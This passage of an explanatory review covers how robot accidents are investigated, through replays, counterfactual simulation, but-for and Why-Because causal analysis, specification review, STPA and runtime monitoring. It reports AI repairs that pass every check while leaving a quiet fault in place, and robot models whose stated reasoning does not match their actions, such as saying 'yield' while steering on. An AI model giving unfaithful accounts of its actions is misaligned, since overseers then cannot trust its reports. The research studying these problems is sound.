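The problem was concentrated in tasks with thin-walled containers. In LingBot-VA's other 45 tasks, only 12 of 146 failures included an artifact. The monitor also raises false alarms. On two other benchmarks, fewer than a third of the flags that people checked were real, so someone has to review the flags before correcting a score.

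### Runs that repeat

If a simulator gives different results each time it runs the same test, a changed outcome may not be due to the changed rule. In November 2019, Afzal, Katz and colleagues surveyed 82 robotics developers for *A Study on the Challenges of Using Robotics Simulators for Testing* (2020). About 85% had used simulation for testing. One developer blamed a "lack of deterministic execution" for unrepeatable results, and another could not reset the simulator Gazebo reliably enough to get good data. The researchers noted that developers who can't reproduce a failure will find it hard to tell whether they have fixed it. Of the 28 developers who had decided against simulation for some project, 15 said it was not realistic enough.

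Tools have improved since then. Zhou and colleagues' replays match the original episodes bit for bit, and fixing the order in which a robot's programs run can make its own software repeatable. But some variation remains. When Li and colleagues repeated their full simulation unchanged, at least 5% of episodes had a different collision outcome.

Investigators can allow for this by running both versions many times. Suppose the original program crashes in 95% of its reruns. A single run of the changed program without a crash is weak evidence that the change made a difference, because the original would also avoid the crash 1 time in 20. If three independent runs of the changed program all avoid it, chance is a poor explanation, because the original would do that in only about 1 in 8,000 sets of three runs.

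### What a counterfactual run can establish

A counterfactual run can show that a changed rule would have led to a different command, and sometimes that it would have prevented the accident. To show that the command would have changed, investigators need only an accurate replay up to the moment when the commands differ. One such test would rerun the Cruise taxi's decision to pull over with a correct diagnosis. It would not need simulated traffic, because the taxi was standing still when it made that decision.

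To conclude that the accident would not have happened, investigators also need a closed-loop simulation that meets several conditions:

- The original program has the accident when it runs in the same simulator.
- The two runs differ only in the rule or reading under investigation.
- The robot's simulated sensor data are good enough for its software to work normally.
- The result stays the same under any reasonable assumption about how people would have behaved.

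The last condition separates two possible changes to the cart. The table assumes that the pallet stays where it is and that anyone behind the cart stands 0.6 m away:

| What people do | Cart waits 30 s | Cart never reverses |
|---|---|---|
| The person stays | Collision at 32.4 s | No collision |
| The person leaves at 20 s | No collision | No collision |
| The person leaves at 20 s and somebody else arrives at 29 s | Collision at 32.4 s | No collision |

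Investigators can say that the cart would not have reversed into anyone if it had lacked the reversing rule. Whether a longer wait would also have prevented this depends on what the person would have done, which no simulator can establish, however realistic it is.

This condition is easier to meet when the simulation covers only a second or two, since other people have little time to react. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school. Waymo's *a commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) cautions that "it's not that simple". Federal regulators opened an investigation.

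The simulation probably requires few assumptions about the child's movements, because the child had almost no time to respond to the car. The human driver, however, is entirely simulated, so the figure of 14 mph depends on the model's assumption about how quickly an attentive person brakes. The comparison also places both drivers in "this same situation", so it doesn't address whether a careful person would have been driving more slowly past a double-parked SUV outside a school.

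## Does a faithful replay show why the robot acted as it did?

Somebody who asks why the cart hit a person may be asking any of three questions:

- Which rule fired? For the cart, the replay showed that it was the reversing rule.
- What caused the collision? Investigators have to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise.
- Which part was the error? This also takes a standard, some statement of what the cart or the people around it were supposed to do.

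An accurate replay answers only the question about rules. If a neural network made the decision, the replay may not answer even that.

### The but-for test

Under the but-for test, a fact counts as a cause of an accident if the accident would not have happened without it. For the cart, the test can be applied by changing one thing at a time and keeping everything else the same:

| Change | Does the cart hit the person? |
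|---|---|
| No reversing rule | No |
| A rear sensor, and a rule to stop for anyone behind | No |
| Reversing 0.5 m instead of 1 m | No, it stops 0.1 m short |
| The person stands 2 m behind the cart | No |
| No pallet in the aisle | No, the cart drives on |
| A more precise front sensor | Yes |

The test usefully rules out the front sensor. But each of the other five changes would have prevented the collision, and the test cannot rank them. Höhl and Ladkin (1997) quote the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who thought people have no right to call one of several necessary conditions "the" cause. For Mill, "the real Cause is the whole of these antecedents".

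To identify an error, investigators need to know what was supposed to happen. Two warehouses could have identical collisions and identical logs, so that the table above would be the same for both. In one, people may walk down the aisle at any time. In the other, a painted line and a written rule keep people out while carts are running. Most people would blame the cart's design in the first warehouse, and many would blame the person, or the lack of a fence, in the second.

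Choosing a repair is separate from deciding what was at fault. A warehouse's managers may fit the robot with a rear sensor because sensors are cheap, even if they think the person was in the wrong place.

### Why-Because graphs

The safety researcher Peter Ladkin developed a method for applying the but-for test to a whole accident. Ladkin's *An Example of Why-Because Analysis* sets out the steps:

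1. List the facts that may have contributed to the accident.
2. Decide which events make up the accident itself. For the Airbus that overran the runway at Warsaw, these were two deaths and the damage to the aircraft.
3. Work backwards. For a pair of facts A and B, ask whether B would still have happened if A had not and everything else had stayed the same. If not, A is a necessary causal factor of B, and an arrow joins them.
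4. Repeat this for each new factor, then look for gaps in the resulting graph.

The test in step 3 comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who asked what would have happened in the "nearest possible world" without A, meaning the one most similar to ours.

Höhl and Ladkin drew such a graph from the official report on Warsaw. Part of it looks like this:

| Event | Factors it depended on |
|---|---|
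| The aircraft hits an earth bank | It overran the runway; a bank stood in its path |
| The aircraft overruns the runway | Excessive speed; an unstable approach; late braking |
| Spoilers and reversers open late | Little weight on the wheels; the design of the braking logic; a gap between that design and what the crew expected; the landing itself |
| Wheel brakes work late | Aquaplaning, which depended on speed, little weight on the wheels and a very wet runway |
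| The runway is very wet | The weather; the amount of water; the condition of the surface |

The graph ended in 16 factors with no further causes, three of them marked as doubtful. The braking logic was one of the 16. Two others, the position of the earth bank and the runway surface, appeared in the body of the official report but not among its probable causes or contributing factors. Höhl and Ladkin call this omission a mistake in reasoning. The impact with the bank killed one pilot and left a passenger unconscious in a cabin that then filled with smoke. Höhl and Ladkin argue that the overrun could have been a minor incident if the area beyond the runway had been clear, but the investigators did not consider moving the bank.

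The airport authority had built the bank for radio equipment. The Polish authorities controlled both omitted factors and also wrote the report. Höhl and Ladkin say they had seen the same pattern in one other investigation, but they draw no conclusion from it.

The graph shows that the bank mattered, but not that putting it there was an error. To judge that, Höhl and Ladkin suggest comparing the bank's position with norms in Western Europe and the United States, which again means finding a standard outside the chain of causes.

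The but-for test also has known weaknesses. At Warsaw, both the impact and the fire damaged the aircraft. It would still have been damaged without the fire, so the test seems to show, absurdly, that the fire caused no damage. Philosophers call such cases overdetermined, and Ladkin advises recognising them and settling the question of cause another way.

Sometimes the test is inconclusive. The passenger died from inhaling carbon monoxide. Clean air would have required a smaller fire, and therefore a gentler impact and perhaps a slower aircraft. Ladkin concludes that this scenario is too different from the real crash to say what would have happened in it, and accepts the pathologist's finding instead.

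Looking for patterns across many logs can also mislead. In a robot navigation experiment, Hossen, Kharade and colleagues (2023) found in *CARE* that runs with more path-planning failures were more likely to complete the mission. The relationship reversed once they accounted for the obstacles along each route.

### A repair that leaves a fault behind

A robot can have several faults at once, and a repair that ends the bad behavior may leave some of them in the code. In *ROBODX*, Dan (2026) measures how often this happens when AI models make the repairs. Dan starts with correct navigation software for a simulated two-wheeled robot and injects one or two faults, each one of 143 kinds of small edit. The model gets the faulty code, a simulator, and a README with the specification and a description of the symptoms. A repair counts as verified if it passes the unit tests, the robot drives correctly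 in 21 missions that the model never sees, and shifting and rotating the whole simulated world shifts and rotates the robot's path with it but doesn't otherwise change the path.

In Dan's main example, one fault makes the robot steer back towards its route with a tenth of the intended strength, and the other removes a cap on the speed command.

| Faults present | Hidden missions failed, out of 21 |
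|---|---|
| Weak steering | 6 |
| Missing cap | 0 |
| Both | 16 |

Dan calls the missing speed cap a quiet fault because it makes no hidden mission fail unless the steering is also weak. With normal steering, the robot turns quickly, so its speed during the turn hardly matters. With weak steering, it turns slowly, and without the cap it keeps its full speed and swings wide. At least 10 of the 16 missions fail only when both faults are present, so each fault is a but-for cause of those failures, and repairing either one would prevent them. Claude Opus 5.5 restored the steering but left the cap out, and its repair passed every check.

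Dan also tested whether models could name the cause without seeing the code. They received measurements of the faulty robot and a list of possible causes. In one version they also received the simulator's output for every candidate, meaning what the same measurements would have been if that candidate were the true cause. The main results cover 94 tasks, of which 50 had two faults:

| Model | Verified repairs of two-fault tasks | Of these, removed both faults | Named the cause from measurements alone | With the simulator's output |
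|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49 of 50 | 17 | 38 of 94 | 94 of 94 |
| GPT 6.1 | 49 of 50 | 25 | 36 of 94 | 93 of 94 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 48 of 50 | 26 | 30 of 94 | 93 of 94 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 27 of 50 | 9 | 27 of 94 | 89 of 94 |

Without the simulator's output, a model has to work out what each candidate would have produced. In a separate run of the main example, Opus chose its own measurements and found that the robot's top speed on a long straight was 0.6 m/s, the rated limit. It concluded that a missing cap was unlikely. But a later line of code also limits the speed, so the robot would have reached 0.6 m/s with or without the cap, and the measurement, though accurate, was no evidence either way. Having the models first write down their own predictions for each candidate gave no detectable improvement.

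The jump to 89–94 correct answers needs careful reading because the simulator's output turns the task into a lookup. A program that only compares the text of the outputs gets all 94 right. Investigators will probably find it more useful that Opus also named every cause when it could query the simulator about one candidate at a time, with a limited number of measurements. The prompt never mentioned that a cause might consist of two faults, so some of the wrong answers may reflect a preference for single-fault causes.

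The repair figures have limits too. All 32 faults that Opus left behind were quiet, and 18 of them were constants whose correct values the README didn't give. When the README gave the correct form of every quiet fault, Opus removed both faults in 14 of 19 verified repairs. The prompt also asked for minimal fixes. Without that request, Opus removed both faults in 24 of 50 repairs. However, on tasks verified in both runs, the six additional full repairs all set a sensor weight to a value different from the original. Dan counts such a change as removing the fault. The faults were artificial, the robot was simulated, and each model had one attempt per task.

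### When a neural network made the decision

An investigator can read the cart's reversing rule in its program. Suppose the cart instead had a camera and a neural network trained to choose between driving, standing still and reversing, with no written rule for the choice. A replay would feed in the recorded image, repeat millions of multiplications and additions, and arrive at "reverse" again. The investigator could pause at any point and see every intermediate number, but the numbers have no labels such as "person" or "blocked aisle", so the replay wouldn't give a reason that anyone could assess.

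Some newer models write out their reasoning before they act, but this text may not show why they acted. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves a robot's performance from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model arrived at its action. The text can match the action at every step and still be a rationalisation if the model computed the action in another way. Sometimes the text and the action don't match. When the researchers added a cyclist to a road scene, the driving model Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would yield but planned a path that steered without slowing down.

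Researchers can apply the but-for test to the text by changing what it says, leaving the images alone and checking whether the action changes. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, did this with DeepThinkVLA, which controls a simulated robot arm. They first compared its stated intentions to grasp or release an object with what the gripper did next:

| Gripper movement after a stated intention | Share of cases |
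|---|---|
| In the stated direction | 9.0% |
| In the opposite direction | 14.9% |
| None above 2 mm | 76.1% |

Some of the cases without movement may be harmless, since the arm could still have been on its way to the object. The opposite movements are harder to explain this way. The arm succeeded in 86 of 100 episodes with its own reasoning text, 90 when that text was replaced with gibberish and 91 when it was removed. These differences could easily be due to chance. Replacing the text did change between 19% and 27% of the gripper commands, but the changes had no clear connection with what the words called for.

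This result may not hold for every task. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) found that the same model's written reasoning did affect the arm's actions in tasks where only language determined the goal.

The evidence on Alpamayo 1.5 is also mixed. Karnik and colleagues corrected the model's reasoning as it drove in simulation. The collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7% in the 300 hardest scenes, but the change over all 888 scenes was too small to be reliable. In one scene, the model planned to drive on because the light for traffic going straight was green. When it was given text that pointed out the yellow left-turn arrow, it planned to stop.

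By contrast, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, found only a weak link between reasoning and action in four driving models, including Alpamayo 1.5. They rewrote each model's reasoning to call for a different manoeuvre, for example to pass a stopped truck on the other side. They subtracted the effect of paraphrasing the reasoning, to allow for the model's sensitivity to wording. The rewritten reasoning changed the planned path much less than blanking the cameras did. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports a single scene in which contradictory reasoning left Alpamayo 1.5's path unchanged.

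These findings can be partly reconciled. Blanking the cameras is a drastic change, so an effect can be small by comparison and still matter. Karnik and colleagues also measured whole drives, where small changes in path can add up, and they found the clearest benefit in scenes the model handled badly. The text probably influences Alpamayo 1.5, but less than the images do, and the size of its influence seems to depend on the scene.

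Training may strengthen the link between a robot model's written reasoning and its movements. *ARC* (2026) found that under two common training methods, the part of the model that produces movements attended little to the written reasoning. It attended considerably more after training on texts that connected the current situation to the intended effect and the next action. This is only indirect evidence, since a network can attend to a word without the word changing the result.

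Other researchers ignore the text and intervene inside the network. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) copies internal activity from one run into another to see whether the arm then reaches for a different object. This can separate information about which object the instruction names from information about where it is. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, split a network's activity into features to study one at a time. They link each feature to things such as the robot's position and movement, then strengthen or weaken that feature to see how the robot's actions change. Changes in these features helped detect and explain failures in simulation and on a physical robot.

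In an accident investigation, it seems best to treat a model's stated reason like a witness statement and check it by rerunning the decision with that text changed. Reversing the reason is a better check than deleting it, because deletion changes nothing if the image alone is enough to produce the action, even if the text alone would also have produced it. The fire and the impact at Warsaw present the same difficulty.

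### What was the machine meant to do?

Even a complete account of how a machine produced its behavior may not show whether the behavior was an error, as the philosopher Saul Kripke argued in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He invented a function, "quus", that gives the same answers as "plus" when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If someone has only added numbers below 57, their answers fit both functions. Kripke asked what makes it true that this person meant plus.

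Kripke objected to the answer that a machine could embody the right function. A real machine handles only finitely many sums before it wears out, while addition covers infinitely many. Machines also break down. If a gear slips and an adding machine gives 5 for 68 + 57, people call this a malfunction because they believe the designer wanted it to add. But a designer could have counted on the gear slipping, and then the same machine would be working perfectly. What counts as a malfunction therefore depends on what the designer intended, which the physical machine does not determine.

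Edward Stabler replied in *Kripke on Functionalism and Automata* (1987) that the usual account of when a physical system computes a function needs only a small addition. Roughly, a machine computes the function whose values it would give if it kept operating under normal conditions. A slipping gear departs from those conditions, and other sciences idealise in the same way. A defender of Kripke can answer that nobody can say which conditions are normal without already knowing what the machine is for.

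Stabler's reply doesn't help with specification errors, though it seems reasonable for ordinary breakdowns, since engineers know a lot about how gears and wires fail. The cart was operating under normal conditions when it reversed into somebody, so on Stabler's account reversing after 10 seconds is what its program computes. To call the rule a mistake, investigators need evidence from outside the cart, such as the written requirement, the programmer's notes or the warehouse's request.

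Dan's benchmark includes a practical version of this problem, a fault that lowers the rate at which the robot's software passes on messages. The robot still drives correctly if this is the only fault, and the README doesn't state the right rate. The change can be identified as a fault only by comparison with the original, which Dan kept. Across ten sets of runs by five models, 114 of 115 verified repairs left the change in place.

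### When nobody had an intention

Often the designer never thought about the case in question. Kripke assumes in his example that the designer had something in mind, even if we cannot learn what it was from the machine.

A programmer's failure to foresee a situation doesn't always matter. The cart's programmer never considered that somebody might walk up behind it, but the requirement that the cart never strike a person still covers that case. Investigators can compare the replay with the requirement and find a clear conflict.

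Suppose that on another day nobody is behind the cart, and a worker removes the pallet at 11 seconds, one second after the cart starts to reverse. The cart finishes reversing the metre at 14 seconds, checks its sensor and drives forward. A manager complains that it wasted time by backing away from a clear aisle. No requirement covers whether the cart should finish the metre or stop as soon as the way is clear, and the programmer never thought about it.

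The rule's purpose gives a reason to stop, since by 11 seconds nobody needed the extra room any more. But a cart that always completes its movement is easier for people nearby to predict. The programmer could have chosen either behavior without contradicting anything written down.

Investigators can ask the programmer, but the programmer will be deciding now, knowing about the complaint, and may not give the same answer as when writing the rule. The manager and the workers in the aisle may also want different things. In such a case the investigators have no earlier intention to compare with the trace. The accurate finding is that the instructions left the case open, and the warehouse has to decide what it wants before anyone can say whether the program needs correcting.

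## How can such errors be found before the robot acts?

Warehouse operators would do better to decide what they want a cart to do before an accident than after one. People can read the specification and look for mistakes, and analysts can search for hazards that arise even when every part works. The robot can also check its assumptions about its environment while it runs, or ask a person when its instructions leave something open.

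### Reading the specification

Researchers often recommend formal specifications on the grounds that people can read them. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested this with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant judged 30 cases. A case showed a game of capture the flag on a grid, together with a specification in signal temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "stay out of this region from step 5 to step 10". The participant had to choose one of three answers:

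- Every plan that meets the specification wins the game.
- No plan can meet the specification.
- Some plans that meet the specification lose the game.

Participants were right 45% of the time on average, compared with about 33% for random guessing. They tended to approve specifications, and were usually right about those that guaranteed a win but usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped checking once they found one winning plan. People could make the same mistake with the cart's reversing rule, because it is easy to picture the cart backing safely away from a pallet.

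Translating the formulas into English made no measurable difference to accuracy, although participants preferred the English versions. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when they were wrong.

The task was new to everyone and the opponents never moved, so the 45% is not an estimate of how well engineers review real robots. Trained readers may do better. In an earlier study that Siu and colleagues summarise, students on a specification course recognised the symbols of the language Z 89% of the time but scored 63% on incomplete operations. There is little other evidence. Of 25 papers that claimed people could interpret temporal-logic specifications, none had tested the claim on anyone but its authors.

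Review takes little effort, so it is worth doing, but a reviewer's approval is weak evidence that a specification is right. Siu and colleagues propose asking reviewers which of several specifications is valid, or adding example runs. An example run with a person behind the cart would make the error obvious, but someone would have to think of including that person.

### Hazards without a broken part

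With many older safety methods, analysts start from a component and consider what happens if it fails. These methods are of little help with the cart, which hit somebody while every component was working. Nancy Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the accidents people want to prevent. Analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls what, then work out when each command would be unsafe, and finally why the controller might give it anyway.

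STPA has analysts consider four ways in which a command can be unsafe. For the cart's command to reverse, the answers might be:

| How the command could be unsafe | Example for the cart |
|---|---|
| The cart doesn't reverse when it should | Somebody clearing the pallet has no room and gets trapped against the cart |
| The cart reverses when it shouldn't | A person is standing behind it |
| It reverses too early, too late or in the wrong order | In the ten seconds before it reverses, somebody walks up behind it |
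| It stops too soon or continues too long | It finishes the metre although a person is 0.6 m away |

The analyst then asks why the program would command the cart to reverse with a person behind it. It would do so because it has no information about the floor behind the cart, which points to a missing sensor or fence.

Leveson and John Thomas report in their *STPA Handbook* (2018) that, in comparisons, STPA found every problem that older methods found as well as others, many of which involved software or arose without any failure. These results are encouraging, but they come from people who developed the method, and finding more hazards doesn't necessarily mean fewer accidents. The method also takes a lot of skilled labor. Even for the cart, three commands and four questions give 12 entries, and each can cover many situations.

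ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard on functional insufficiencies, divides situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers analyse the known hazardous situations and change the design or restrict where the vehicle may drive. They also test widely to find unknown hazardous situations until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Showing that collisions are rare can take a great deal of testing. If a cart runs for N hours without hitting anyone, the 95% upper limit on its collision rate is about 3/N per hour. To support a claim of less than one collision in 10,000 hours, the warehouse would need 30,000 hours without a collision, such as 100 carts running for 300 hours each. Even then, the figure applies only if people behave the same way after the trial.

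### Checking assumptions while the robot runs

A formal specification lists its assumptions about the environment, so a program can compare them with what the robot's sensors detect. Meng and Kress-Gazit (2024), in *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications*, built a system that also tries to repair the specification:

1. After each step, a monitor checks whether the change it has just observed violates any "always" assumption.
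2. If one fails, the robot stops its current action. The system weakens the assumption just enough to allow what happened.
3. The system tries to synthesize a new controller from the weakened specification.
4. If no controller exists, the system searches for new skills, such as another route, that would make the task possible again. A motion planner checks whether the robot can physically carry them out.

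They demonstrated this on a wheeled robot with an arm, which had to take a cup to one table when it was full and to another when it was empty. During a single run, they broke its assumptions three times:

| What happened | Time to find new skills | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| A stone appeared where the robot was going to put a block | 16 s | Put the block where the stone had been |
| The cup became empty while the robot was carrying it to the table for full cups | 10.7 s | Took the cup back |
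| A cone appeared on the robot's route | 95 s | Took another route |

The stone and the cone both violated the assumption that obstacles stay where they are. After the stone moved, the system added only that particular movement to what the specification allowed, so it did not generalize to other movements.

Searching for new skills becomes very slow as the number of variables grows. *INPROVF* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to propose the skills and a synthesis tool to check them. When a proposal failed, the system described the problem to the model in plain English and prompted it again, up to five times. In tests on 12 violations, with three runs each, 35 of the 36 runs produced a verified repair. Without these descriptions, the success rate fell to 72%.

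In the small factory example, the new method took 92 seconds on average and the old one took 144. The old method didn't finish any of the larger examples within the 50-minute limit. When the researchers removed the limit for one of these examples, the old method ran for more than five hours and then crashed.

Using a language model here is reasonably safe because the robot never uses a proposal that fails the formal check. But a proof covers only what is in the specification, so a verified new route may still lead through a crowd if the specification has no rule about crowds.

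Monitoring has other limits. The cart, for example, had no sensor to check the floor behind it. A monitor may also detect a violation too late. Meng and Kress-Gazit point out that their system cannot recover if an obstacle enters the region the robot is already in, because the robot has then broken its safety rule. A repair that takes 95 seconds is useful only if the robot can safely stand still for that long.

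### Asking a person

A robot can also ask about a doubtful assumption before it starts. *Resolving Ambiguity via Dialogue to Correct Unsynthesizable Controllers for Free-Flying Robots* (Rosser, Arkin and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example, a system that treats a failure to synthesize a controller as a sign that the person and the robot have different information.

The system was tested in a simulation of the International Space Station. The robot's map contained three modules, Kibo, Harmony and Columbus, but no connections between them. In one test, a person told the robot that Kibo was connected to Harmony and then sent it from Kibo to Columbus. No controller could guarantee that the robot would get there, so the system added possible connections to a copy of its map, one at a time, until such a controller existed. It asked whether Kibo was connected to Columbus, and the person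 said no. It then asked whether Harmony was connected to Columbus, the person said yes, and the robot set off. The system took a few seconds to work out each question.

This demonstration was small: the language model was trained on 15 sentences, and the system could fill in only one missing fact at a time. Its main weakness is that it asks questions only when the task looks impossible. The cart's false assumption made its task look possible, so a system like this would not have asked whether anyone ever walked behind the cart.

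Later work bases the decision to ask on how uncertain the robot's planner is. In *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), Ren and colleagues had a language model score several possible next actions. They set a threshold using example requests for which they knew the right action, so that the right action would pass with a chosen probability. The robot acts if only one option passes and asks for help if several do. If it is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one, it might ask which to use. The chosen probability is guaranteed only if new requests are similar to the examples.

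Asking also takes up people's time. During the San Francisco blackout, many Waymo cars asked for help at once and the requests backed up. A robot that asks about everything would be of little use, and people might start to approve its requests without thinking.

### A reward as evidence

A robot that maximises a reward function usually treats that function as a correct description of its goal. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes making the robot uncertain about its goal. The robot treats the written reward as evidence about the reward the designer intended, taking into account the environment the designer had in mind.

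In one example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer tests the robot where there is only dirt and grass, but it later encounters lava. The stated reward has no penalty for lava. But the designer had no reason to include one for a place without lava, so the robot cannot tell from the omission whether lava is safe.

The calculation gives each candidate for the intended reward a probability:

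P(w | stated reward) ∝ P(w) × e^(β w·φ) / Z(w)

Here w is the candidate's list of weights for features such as dirt, grass and lava, and P(w) is its prior probability. The vector φ describes how much of each feature the robot encounters when it follows the stated reward in the designer's test environment, so w·φ is how good that behavior would be if w were the intended reward. Z(w) adjusts for how good the alternatives would have been, and β is higher for a more competent designer. With no lava in the test environment, the lava weight doesn't affect the result, so candidates that differ only in that weight keep their initial relative probabilities.

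The robot still has to decide what to do with its uncertainty. Suppose that reaching the target is worth 20 points and each step costs 1. A direct route takes 6 steps and crosses one square of unfamiliar terrain, while a detour takes 10. If the square is equally likely to be worth 50, 0 or −50 points, the totals are:

| Route | Square worth 50 | Worth 0 | Worth −50 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
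| Direct | 64 | 14 | −36 | 14 | −36 |
| Detour | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A robot that maximises the average takes the direct route, just as it would if it were certain the square was worth nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route with the best worst case. In their simulated grid worlds, this robot entered lava much less often than one that took the stated reward literally. The method worked less well when the reward depended on a classifier that had learned to recognise only familiar kinds of terrain.

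The method makes the robot too cautious. The researchers note that their robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold if it had never seen one, and suggest that it should ask the designer instead. They didn't test the method on a physical robot, or with rewards that people had written for a real task.

### When the right intention is not a candidate

Inverse reward design works only if the candidate rewards include the intended one, or something close to it. Such methods identify the candidate most likely to be right, but they don't show whether any candidate is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and it is the main objection Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues raise in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020).

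For example, a person might push a robot arm down because they want it to carry cups close to the table. If none of the robot's candidates includes distance from the table, it has to explain the push in some other way and may learn something the person never meant. Similarly, if a worker shoves the cart forward, away from their legs, and its candidates concern only the distance to the object in front, it could infer that people want it to park closer to pallets.

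In Bobu and colleagues' method, the robot also estimates how well its best candidate objectives explain what the person did. If none explains it well, the robot learns less from that push. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), four of the same researchers had already found that a similar approach reduced unintended learning when people corrected a real robot arm.

Adding more candidates doesn't fully solve the problem. With a large set, some wrong candidate will usually explain any single push fairly well, so the robot may conclude that the person was slightly clumsy when the right candidate is actually missing. Bobu and colleagues think the robot would need many more corrections to tell the difference.

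Sometimes there may be no correct reward to find. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) considers people whose understanding of the task differs from the robot's real situation. A reward can produce what a person wants in the world they imagine but something else in the real one. The paper proves that in some such cases, every reward that seems right to the person will lead to behavior they didn't expect.

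The designer may also have had no view of what the robot should do. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes that the designer implicitly knows the true reward, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes a true reward that is too complex to write down exactly. The programmer never considered whether the cart should finish its metre after somebody removes the pallet, so neither assumption fits that case.

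### What robot developers test

It is hard to say how many developers use any of these methods. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 247 papers on testing robots and compared them with the techniques in software-testing standards. It counted 47 papers on deriving tests from a robot's specified or visible behavior, 41 on testing in the field, 8 on feeding the software many random inputs, and only 2 that used the structure of the code.

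No papers were found on two standard techniques that would be easy to apply to the cart. Boundary value analysis tests values on either side of a limit, such as 0.49 m and 0.51 m. It would catch a threshold mistyped as 0.05 m, but not the error in the reversing rule, which is wrong at every distance. Decision table testing lists every combination of conditions. With the conditions "reading below 0.5 m" and "stopped for 10 seconds", the table has four rows, and all of them look sensible. Adding "somebody is behind the cart" makes eight rows, and in one of them the cart reverses into that person.

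These counts cover only published papers, so companies may well use both techniques without writing about them. But Chur and colleagues also conclude that developers often choose unusual cases from experience instead of working through them systematically. They mention one project, by Huck and colleagues, that comes close to automating a hazard analysis. It searches simulations for human actions that lead to dangerous robot behavior.

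### Cases that nobody thought of

A test generator can produce combinations that no person would have imagined, but only from the things it is programmed to vary. Suppose a simulator puts somebody behind the cart as it reverses in 1 run in 1,000. Over 3,000 runs, the chance of at least one collision is about 95%. If the simulator varies only the pallet's position and how long it stays there, no number of runs will produce that collision.

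The other methods have the same limit. Reviewers can object only to situations they think of. STPA's questions help analysts think of more situations, but the analysts still have to identify the people, ladders and cables themselves. A monitor covers only the assumptions that somebody wrote down and the sensors can check, and inverse reward design covers only differences that its candidate reward functions can express.

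Even if a test produces the situation that triggers the error, somebody has to recognise the result as wrong. Software testers call this the oracle problem. A simulator that records collisions would flag the cart hitting a person, but it can't flag an error where nobody at the warehouse has decided what the cart should do.

Field trials partly avoid the first limit, because a real warehouse contains things that nobody put into a simulator. Chur and colleagues describe exploratory field tests, which developers run specifically to uncover unexpected behavior. The robot is already acting during these tests, so somebody has to be ready to stop it. A trial would reveal the fault in the reversing rule only if a person happened to walk up behind a stopped cart.
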